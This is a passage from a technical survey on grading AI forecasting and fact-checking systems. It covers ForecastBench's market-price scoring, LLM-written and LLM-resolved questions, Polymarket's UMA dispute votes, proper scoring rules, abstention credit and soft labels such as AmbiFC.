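Half of the questions, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month, come from templates filled with public data. These questions resolve on fixed dates 7 days to 10 years ahead. The other half come from Metaculus and from prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price works as a probability. In the 2024 design, while a question from this second half is open, the grader scores a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's market price or crowd forecast. Once the question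 resolves, the grader uses the real outcome instead.

Karger and colleagues justify scoring unresolved questions against the market price by noting that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. But until a question resolves, nobody can score better than a system that copies the price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) includes an example. Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, so it had a reason to pick this case. The day before the election, Polymarket gave Josh Turek, the Democrat in Iowa, a 43% chance, while the superforecasters gave him 52%, and he won.

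| Forecast for Turek | Provisional score against the market price | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (superforecasters) | (0.52 − 0.43)² = 0.008 | (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230 |
| 43% (copied from the market) | 0 | (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325 |

Lower scores are better, so the provisional scores would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Errors in such cases are the worst kind for a user of AI verdicts, because a system is most useful when it is right and the crowd is wrong.

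### Where AI forecasters stand

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare superforecasters with newer systems. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

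*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed the scores on resolved market questions as of 11 August. ForecastBench now reports an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Forecasters on the main leaderboard's question sets see a market price taken ten days before their forecasts are due.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
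| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The last two rows are medians over 30 runs, so they are a poor guide to the newest models. They still show how much of a score can come from a number in the prompt. An evaluator who gives a chatbot the current market price or another fact-checker's rating should also report the score a system would get by repeating it.

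Other results from late 2026 also put AI forecasters about level with the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. But in *ForecastGym* (2026), three recent models and the average of all the models tested did worse than the market price, as did even a blend weighted towards the price.

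### Questions written and resolved by language models

ForecastBench's templates make questions easy to produce but repetitive, and varied questions take people time to write. Bosse and colleagues automated the whole process. In autumn 2025, their AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could later find the answer. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three, and 1,499 were left after they removed duplicates.

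In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 joined them. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes each, and found four mistakes: two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled.

From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver gets 4.9% of questions wrong and that 3.9% of questions need annulling. The raw rates are 4% and 3%, but the estimates add one imaginary case of each kind, so 3 in 100 becomes 4 in 102. They compare their annulment rate with about 8% on Metaculus. However, their questions all ended within about three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades, which leaves more time for problems to arise. The 95% interval for their annulment rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, also includes 8%.

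The automated resolver matched the expert on 96 of 100 questions, while AVeriTeC's two sets of annotators agreed on about 71 of 100 claims. If the sample had the same split of answers as the full set, 71% "No" and 29% "Yes", chance agreement would be about 0.58 and kappa about 0.90, well above AVeriTeC's 0.50. Fixing the criteria in advance must explain part of the difference, but discarding nine in ten of the drafts also contributes.

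The resolver often fails to recognise that a question has no answer. It annulled 5 of the 1,499 questions, though the expert's sample suggests that around 45 should have been annulled. All five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They also struggled to show that something had not happened, a serious problem in a set where most answers are "No". One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents found no news of such additions and got the answer wrong, because checking required searching the list itself.

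A cheaper method is to write questions from news that has already been published. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model generated 745,000 questions with known answers from about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question. Of the questions selected from the rest, over 40% contained their own answer, so the researchers rewrote or discarded them. They kept 52,183 questions, or 7% of the original set.

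As a check, another model read each question with its article and gave the recorded answer 95% of the time. This check cannot detect an error in the article itself, so a question built from the first reports about REN would have passed with the false story as its answer.

Models have also resolved questions that people wrote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a study by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket markets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that it was right on 99.7% of sports markets, where official results exist, but only 84–85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between subjects fits what Bosse and colleagues found about missing or awkward sources.

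### What fact-checkers can borrow

Graders of news verdicts could do what writers of forecasting questions do, and the most useful habit to adopt is fixing the date, the source and the criteria before anyone gives a verdict. For example, once ENTSO-E had appointed its panel on the blackout, someone could have asked, "Will the panel's final report name an oversupply of solar power as the main cause?" The report did not name it as the main cause, so the answer is no. The report's discussion of the fixed settings of renewable plants would not justify changing that label, because the question was about oversupply.

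It is harder to write questions about past events when no institution is due to report on them. For example, authentic laboratory records could one day prove Li-Meng Yan's claim that someone made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory, but it is hard to name an event that would show the claim to be false and so resolve the question as "No". A question writer can ask instead whether the World Health Organization will endorse the claim by 2030. That question will resolve, but a "No" could mean that the virus came from an animal or just that China had released no more data. Even a clairvoyant who could see only the future could not settle the original claim if no further evidence ever came out.

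Causal claims fail the clairvoyance test more fundamentally, because even someone who could see everything that will ever happen would not see what would have happened at Varen without the strike. Forecasters approach such claims through conditional questions, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges for AI. For example, they might ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, and how likely it is if they lose. The difference between the two probabilities is at best a clue to the effect of a win, since whatever helps a party win could also cause a crash. Only one of the two conditions will come true, and Metaculus scores that forecast and annuls the other, so nobody scores the difference.

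Claims that mislead by omission pass every test in the guidelines. "Solar plants were supplying around 60% of Spain's power when the grid collapsed" has a date, a number and a public source, and it resolves as true, but it misleads a reader who takes it as an explanation of the blackout. AVeriTeC's annotators could mark such a claim as cherry-picked because they were allowed to consider what it left out. A question writer could do the same only by listing in advance the facts an honest account must include, and people who disagree about the claim will usually disagree about that list.

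## Who decides when an outcome is disputed

Even with careful criteria, people still disagree about the answers to some questions at the deadline, and somebody has to decide. On Metaculus, the site's administrators decide, and for some important or confusing questions they appoint a "resolution council", a person or panel with the authority to do so. Kalshi has the final say on all its markets, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). Its competitor Polymarket sends disputes on its international platform to a vote among anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, with one vote per token.

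| | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Administrators or a council | The exchange | UMA token holders |
| On what evidence | The source named in the question, or a substitute | Whatever the contract specifies | The market's rules, plus anything people post in UMA's online chat |
| What the deciders can lose | Their reputation | Customers, and their standing with the regulator | Part of their tokens, if they vote with the minority |
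| Appeal | Administrators can correct a mistaken resolution | Only to a regulator or court | Only to a court |

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) compares the exchange's method with the token vote. An exchange has to handle every market itself, while a vote spreads the work but has no independent check if the voters manipulate it. The paper gives exchanges full marks for preventing manipulation, but only because it assumes that the exchange is honest. The exchange may not be neutral, since it writes the rules, earns fees from the trading and decides the result.

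Polymarket also had a legal reason to outsource its disputes. Adopting UMA in 2022 strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

### From a proposed answer to a payout

Polymarket's current documentation describes the following process:

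1. Once the outcome is known, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.
2. Anyone has two hours to dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer is final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal and another two-hour wait.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. People argue and post evidence in UMA's chat channels for 24 to 48 hours.
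5. The token holders vote for about 48 hours.
6. Each winning share in the market pays $1, and losing shares pay nothing.

An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, while one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Voters submit their choices in secret and reveal them afterwards, and those who chose the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. UMA requires 65% of the vote for a decision.

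Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* lists the usual reward for a correct proposal as $5 and explains that nobody can challenge an answer after the two hours are up. With $5 to gain and $750 to lose, a proposer has to be right more than 99.3% of the time to make money, provided that somebody catches every mistake. A wrong answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* uses the example of a baseball market, Astros against Dodgers, that settled on the wrong answer.

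Some markets now restrict who can propose an outcome, although the documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a new contract that lets Polymarket limit proposals on a market to a list of approved addresses. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. To get on the list, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that the list had 177 addresses in November 2025 and that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

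That is UMA's own account of one month. Some experienced proposers objected that most of the approved addresses were bots and that the main weakness was in checking proposals rather than in making them. According to Polymarket Guide, a representative of Risk Labs, which manages the list, replied that the approved addresses had already made 96% of recent proposals. If the list did cause the improvement, the proposers it excluded must have been making most of the mistakes, even though they made only about 4% of the proposals.

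Polymarket has since moved some markets away from this process or changed how they connect to it. Its newer US platform doesn't use UMA, and its short-term price markets settle automatically from a data feed. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a 2026 contract that links UMA to the new version of Polymarket's markets and allows a reversible pause before anyone proposes an answer.

### Disputes over what happened

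In March 2025, people traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Public evidence was good enough to settle the question, and it showed that the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Someone proposed "Yes" anyway, others challenged it, and the vote wrongly came out "Yes". According to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite, Polymarket called this an unprecedented "governance attack" by a single large holder of UMA.

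A March 2026 market on the question "Will Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March?" was harder to resolve. About $12 million depended on the answer. Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked President Trump if he had spoken to the Chinese president about it, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media often report calls between the two leaders but never confirmed one that month.

On 29 March, the market's odds of a conversation climbed to 96.5% without fresh news. Devor thinks a voter with about 10% of the votes probably caused the rise by announcing a "Yes" in the chat. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" of a conversation in March. Dozens of voters switched sides and the market resolved as "No".

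That was a defensible reading of the evidence. But a yes-or-no market has no way to record that nobody could establish what happened, so the uncertainty became a "No". AVeriTeC's annotators could have labelled the same claim "not enough evidence". Anyone who builds a dataset from resolved markets will inherit many "No" labels that reflect this kind of uncertainty.

Writing the standard of proof into the question doesn't always prevent a dispute. In a 2024 market, people bet more than $1 million on whether "a preponderance of evidence" suggested that Barron Trump had helped to create a cryptocurrency called DJT. UMA's voters decided that the evidence available on 23 June was not enough. Polymarket publicly disagreed and promised a "near-term solution", DL News reported.

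### Disputes over what the words meant

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that the market "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" drew over $200 million in trading. It would resolve to "Yes" if the Ukrainian president appeared in public in a "suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others said a suit needed a tie or a matching set. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the vote settled on "No". Losing traders complained that a few large holders had decided the outcome on taste. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the accusation of manipulation.

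Everyone in this dispute had seen the same pictures, so more evidence could not have helped. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that one trader admitted to betting on how UMA would rule, not on the underlying facts. When enough people trade that way, the market price becomes a forecast of how UMA's voters will rule. That is a problem for tests like ForecastBench that have graded unresolved questions against the market price.

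The 2026 dispute that matters most for graders concerned Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, which holds large amounts of bitcoin. Traders in a prediction market bet on whether it would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, with about $85 million at stake, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for roughly $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

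Nobody seriously disputed that Strategy's bitcoin sale had happened, but traders disagreed about whether 31 May was only the deadline for the sale or also the deadline for evidence of it. On the day of the filing, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." By then, traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the market as "No". In the final vote, 98.6% of the voting power supported "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

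A cutoff on evidence has some merit, because without one a market might have to stay open for as long as a company could keep a secret. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, also dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule, which for Strategy's sale would be 1 June at the earliest. But a cutoff like this should be in the rules before anyone bets. Polymarket's policy is that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question, and the losing traders argue that this one did. One of them complained on X that voters had no choice but to ratify a rule Polymarket had just added. Some traders have since sued.

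A chatbot asked on 2 June whether Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May should have said yes. A dataset that copied Polymarket's resolution without its note would mark that answer wrong.

Two weeks later, a dispute over the word "permanent" held up a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a permanent end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

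### How often outcomes are disputed

Very few markets go to a vote. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% had done so over the previous 12 months. In data from October 2025, Wen and colleagues found that users had disputed 0.4% of events at least once (558 of 140,582).

The 0.21% figure is somewhat doubtful. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 contracts that went through the process in a year, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. If both figures are right, Polymarket ran around 950,000 markets in that time. But ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted only 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Polymarket may be counting many short-term price markets, which leave little to dispute.

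Disputes are also far more common in heavily traded markets. Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, with over $1 billion in trading, an average of more than $4 million each. In ACDC's data, the average market had about $125,000. The comparison is rough because trading grew a lot over those years, but a low overall dispute rate offers little reassurance to someone whose questions are about wars and elections.

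Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by their result:

| Result | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to say | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

In more than half the cases, the voters decided that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one, though that answer may later have turned out to be right. "Unknown" is the closest equivalent to an annulment, and it is rarer than annulment on Metaculus (roughly 8%). There is no rate of overturned votes because nobody inside the system can overturn one, but Devor reports that Polymarket once refunded traders after disagreeing with a result.

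Language models were bad at predicting which markets would be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 events, half of them disputed, and the best model was right 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events rather than messy wording, but wording may matter more than they suggest. If half of all disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too soon, the models could hardly have predicted those from the rules, and a test of only the disputes over meaning might have produced a different result.

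### Voters who have bet on the answer

UMA's voters can bet on the markets they rule on, and many do. Devor's team randomly sampled 50 markets that had gone to a vote and found voters with active bets in 36 (72%). In every case, the vote matched the bet. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Chepkova summarises, found a voter with a direct stake in only about 20% of disputes, but it linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The gap between the two percentages for markets is too large to be sampling error, so the two newspapers probably covered different periods or counted stakes differently.

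The matching votes are weaker evidence of self-interest than they seem, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "No" will bet on "No" and then vote "No". A better test would compare these voters with others in the same dispute who had no bet, or check whether the bettors bought their shares after the dispute began.

Defenders of the system have three replies. Polymarket points out that voters must stake tokens and lose some if they vote incorrectly. A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, told the Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Lambur told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result.

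Scout has a point, because the people who know a market's rules best often trade in it. But courts and scientific journals find experts without a stake, mostly by paying them or appealing to their sense of duty.

Polymarket's reply is weaker. The penalty falls on voters who disagree with the majority, and the majority can be wrong, as it was about the minerals deal. Several people told DL News that this pushes token holders to vote for the answer they expect to win, and one token holder admitted in a private chat to voting against their own view. Secret ballots should make copying harder, but voters still announce their intentions in the chat. This also undermines Lambur's argument, since a large holder who influences other voters can change a result without having enough votes to do it alone.

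Nine wallets cast about half of all the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Bloomberg. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth roughly $46 million. At that price, 65% of them would have cost about $30 million, though buying that many would have driven the price up. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the voters' tokens at the time. In 24 of them, an attacker who could capture all the money in the market could in principle have gained more than the tokens needed to control the vote were worth. Those 24 are under 1% of the disputed markets, but they are also the ones most worth attacking. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

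### Adding an appeal, or an AI judge

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who thinks a vote produced the wrong result could post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers. If the reviewers agreed, the voters responsible would lose tokens, which would be used to compensate the traders. The design also pays voters for checking. In simulations that assumed a check costs $4 on average, rewards of about $480 or less per market were enough in 99% of cases.

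This would have helped with the minerals deal, but not with the suit or the bitcoin sale. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude cases like the last two, because it is unfair to punish a voter for a wrong answer when the rules don't determine a right one.

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the voters. They gave five models 259 disputed markets and told them to search only for information from before the decision. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the official result 89.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.0%. A prompt instruction does little to prevent temporal leakage, so some models may have read about the results. The 259 also seem to include markets with a single dispute, which settle without a vote. Agreement with UMA also isn't the same as being right, since a model that read the evidence on the minerals deal correctly would have been marked wrong.

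### What fact-check labels could borrow, and the price

Makers of fact-checking datasets could adopt several of these safeguards: an adjudicator who did not write the original label, a written reason for each ruling, a period for challenges, a date after which the label is final, and a record of who disagreed. The table gives a rough cost estimate for 1,000 claims. It assumes professionals at $50 an hour who take 30 minutes per claim, the limit Allen and colleagues set for their fact-checkers. It also assumes that two labellers disagree on 29% of claims, as AVeriTeC's teams did.

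| Safeguard | Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second label for every claim, to find the disagreements | 500 hours | $25,000 |
| A separate adjudicator for 290 disputed claims | 145 hours | $7,250 |
| A written reason for each ruling, at 10 minutes each | 48 hours | $2,400 |
| A 30-day challenge period, paying $50 for each of 70 errors found | 35 hours of review | $5,250 and a month's delay |
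| A final date | None | Some labels stay wrong |
| A record of dissent | None, once the labels exist | Almost nothing |

The total is about $40 per claim. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three annotators, so a cheaper version is possible. Most of the money goes to finding disagreements. A dataset maker who can't afford that could have two people label a random tenth of the claims to at least estimate how common disagreements are.

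An adjudicator can have a conflict of interest without betting. An AI developer whose system is on the leaderboard gains whenever a label changes in its favour, much like a UMA voter with a position. Developers should be able to challenge labels, because they have the best reason to look for mistakes, but they shouldn't decide those challenges. They will challenge only the labels that lowered their scores, so the organisers need to pay somebody to check the labels that every system's verdict matched.

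The written reason is probably the most useful item in the table for the effort it takes. It would let a later user see that Strategy's "No" was based on the date of the disclosure, and change the label if they wanted to know about the sale instead. It also helps distinguish disputes about facts, which new evidence may reopen, from disputes about the meaning of a word like "suit", which it won't.

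Two hours is far too short a challenge period for a dataset that nobody is watching. The right deadline for finalizing an outcome depends on the claim. The expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout would have missed a six-month deadline but met a one-year deadline. Later corrections can go into a version record.

Recording dissent takes little more than an extra column, but the format has to allow for it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true when Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. The record is also of little use unless labellers are free to disagree. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, so the 98.6% vote on Strategy's bitcoin is very weak evidence of how many voters thought "No" was right.

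## Scoring verdicts when labels come late or stay uncertain

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, ignores how confident a system was. Suppose that on 2 May 2025 one chatbot had put the chance that an oversupply of solar power caused the Iberian blackout at 45%, and another had put it at 1%. Both answers would count as "false" and therefore as correct, although the first was easier to defend on that day's evidence. Scoring by accuracy gives a system no incentive to report its actual confidence, since 51% scores the same as 99%. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the main measure.

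### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Let *p* be the probability a system gives that a claim is true, and let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The two usual scores are penalties, so lower is better:

- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln *p* if the claim is true, −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a system expects its best score by stating the probability it believes. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If the system believes *q* and reports *p*, its expected penalty is

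*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. (The squared error in VeriTaS works the same way on a scale from −1 to 1.)

A system can also change its verdict as evidence arrives. Here is one that grows more confident over three days in a claim that proves true:

| Day | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
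|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 0.0675 | 0.26 |

A system that gave 0.80 on all three days would have a better mean Brier score, 0.04. That doesn't show that it judged the first day's evidence better, because that evidence may have justified only 0.60. The evaluator also needs a rule for days when a system gives no answer. A system that first answered on day 3, with 0.95, would score 0.0025 if only the days it answered counted, but 0.1675 if the evaluator filled in 0.5 for the days it missed.

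Daily averages also reward overstated probabilities when true claims settle faster than false ones. If true claims settle after one day and false ones after ten, the first day's verdict determines the whole score for a true claim but only a tenth of the score for a false one. A system that estimates a 50% chance that a claim is true on day 1 therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 91%. Scoring every claim at fixed ages, such as one day and one week after it appeared, removes this incentive, provided that the evaluator still scores the verdicts at those ages when a claim settles sooner.

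### Wrong labels and uneven mixes

A proper score rewards a system for predicting the label, which may differ from the truth. When the label is wrong, the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a system that was confident in the correct answer. Suppose two systems always favor the correct answer, one with 99.9% confidence and the other with 90%, and a random 5% of the test labels are wrong. The more confident system has an average log loss of about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the other (using natural logarithms, where lower is better), even though it would have the lower loss if every label were correct.

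| | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, 99.9% sure | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| Always right, 90% sure | 0.050 | 0.22 |

When some labels are wrong, the logarithmic score can strongly favour a forecaster that hedges over one that does not, while the Brier score barely distinguishes them. Paleka and colleagues prove a general version of this. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of labels are wrong, a forecaster improves its expected logarithmic score by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. They recommend reporting both scores, but for labels as error-prone as those on news claims, the Brier score is safer for ranking systems.

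Like accuracy, Brier scores depend on the mix of true and false claims. If 8% of claims are true, as in the fact-checks that Wack and Warren counted, a system that gives every claim an 8% chance of being true scores 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074 without assessing any of them. If half the claims are true, a system that gives every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25.

The mix of questions also determines which skills matter to the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin flips and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5% rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. An evaluator who cares about rare true rumours should therefore report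 the score on them separately.

### Setting the reward for abstaining

Many systems answer in words and give no probability, so the evaluator has to decide how to score "I don't know." Plain accuracy gives it no credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

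One proposed rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. A system that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty for errors creates the same incentive. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the threshold is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which raises it to 80%.

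The threshold *t* should depend on the stakes. If confirming a false rumour does three times as much harm as confirming a true one does good, *t* should be 0.75. If *t* is too high, the best policy is never to answer.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims that professionals had already checked. One of its measures, "abstention-friendly accuracy", counts every abstention as a success. This is the extreme case, *t* = 1, in which a program that always abstained would score 100%. The table applies other values of *t* to the paper's results for two models instructed to act as professional fact-checkers. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 38% of the claims and was right on 89% of those. For o1-preview, the figures were 72% and 84%.

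| Credit for abstaining (*t*) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The two models swap ranks at a credit of about 0.78. At a credit of 0.9, GPT-4o scores 0.896, just below the 0.900 for a program that never answers. Neither model was told about these credits, and either might have answered differently if it had been.

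Kalai and colleagues would therefore state the scoring rule in the question. In their trial on SimpleQA, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as *t* rose. But Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon then tested small open models at several stages of training. With *t* at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These models were reacting to the option to abstain and ignoring the stakes set by *t*. Larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a system weighs the stakes.

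For news, the evaluator also has to separate two kinds of abstention. "I don't know" describes the system's own uncertainty, while "not enough evidence" is a verdict on the claim and can be wrong. A flat credit for abstaining gives both answers the same score, whether one search would have settled the claim or nobody could have settled it. Evaluators can use dated labels like LiveFact's to distinguish these cases.

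Asking for a probability avoids fixing *t*. A system with no information about a claim can output 0.5, which receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the claim proves true or false. The Brier score is in effect an average over every possible threshold, so it suits users with different stakes. A reader who would act on 60% confidence and an editor who needs 95% can both use the same probability.

### Soft labels and AmbiFC

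When labellers disagree, a dataset maker can keep the spread of their answers as a soft label instead of choosing one answer. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) built *AmbiFC* this way. Crowd workers rewrote yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine as 10,722 claims. Other workers read passages from a relevant Wikipedia page and judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. If either of the first two workers saw support or refutation, at least three more judged the passage.

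Workers could also flag doubts by marking a verdict "uncertain" or a neutral passage "relevant". At least one worker did so for 52% of the 51,369 claim-passage pairs. Among pairs with five or more judgements, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.55 when nobody flagged a doubt and 0.21 when somebody did. The workers evidently knew when another reading was possible. A single label per pair would have matched 93% of the judgements for unflagged test pairs but only 67% for flagged ones.

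Glockner and colleagues then trained models to predict the spread of labels. Their strictest measure is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of each label. A model trained on single labels scored 0.77, and one trained on the full spread scored 0.83. This gain is modest, but it matters most for pairs that a single label describes least well. Adding the flagged pairs to the training data of a similar model raised its score on flagged test pairs from 0.64 to 0.75.

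### What a 70–30 split rewards

Suppose 70% of labellers call a claim true and 30% call it false. An evaluator can score a verdict against the majority label, or score it against each labeller's label and average the scores.

| Probability given to "true" | Brier score against the majority | Average Brier score against the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
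| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Scoring a verdict against the majority label rewards certainty in that label, whereas scoring it against the split among labellers rewards predicting the split. The second method can rank a verdict of 0.5 above full confidence in the majority's answer. This is fair if the minority had good reasons, but if they were careless, it penalises a system for being sure of something true.

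Five labellers also give only a rough estimate of what a larger group would say. If 70% of all qualified people would say "true", a random five will have a majority for "false" about 16% of the time. A system that knows the real share is 70% scores best on average by reporting 0.7 under squared error, but by reporting 0.8 under total variation distance, because in more than half of such samples at least four of the five say "true". So total variation distance, AmbiFC's strictest measure, is not a proper score when the labels come from a small sample.

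### Uncertainty about the world or about words

A 70–30 split among annotators can reflect different readings of a claim rather than a 70% chance that it is true. One claim in AmbiFC was "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and the passage explained that keeping one is legal in Britain. Five annotators chose "refuted", one chose "supported" and one chose neither. They disagreed about whether the claim covered the whole world or just Britain, not about the facts.

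Glockner and colleagues examined 384 pairs for inferences that a reader had to make, to see how common this was. Agreement dropped most when words were vague or conditions were missing, such as the country in the skunk claim. Together with simple features such as length and negation, the inferences accounted for 37% of the variation in agreement. Some of the rest is probably due to carelessness. One kind of inference does concern the world, however. Given a passage stating that most adults have four wisdom teeth, three workers concluded that having six is rare, while two thought the passage didn't settle it.

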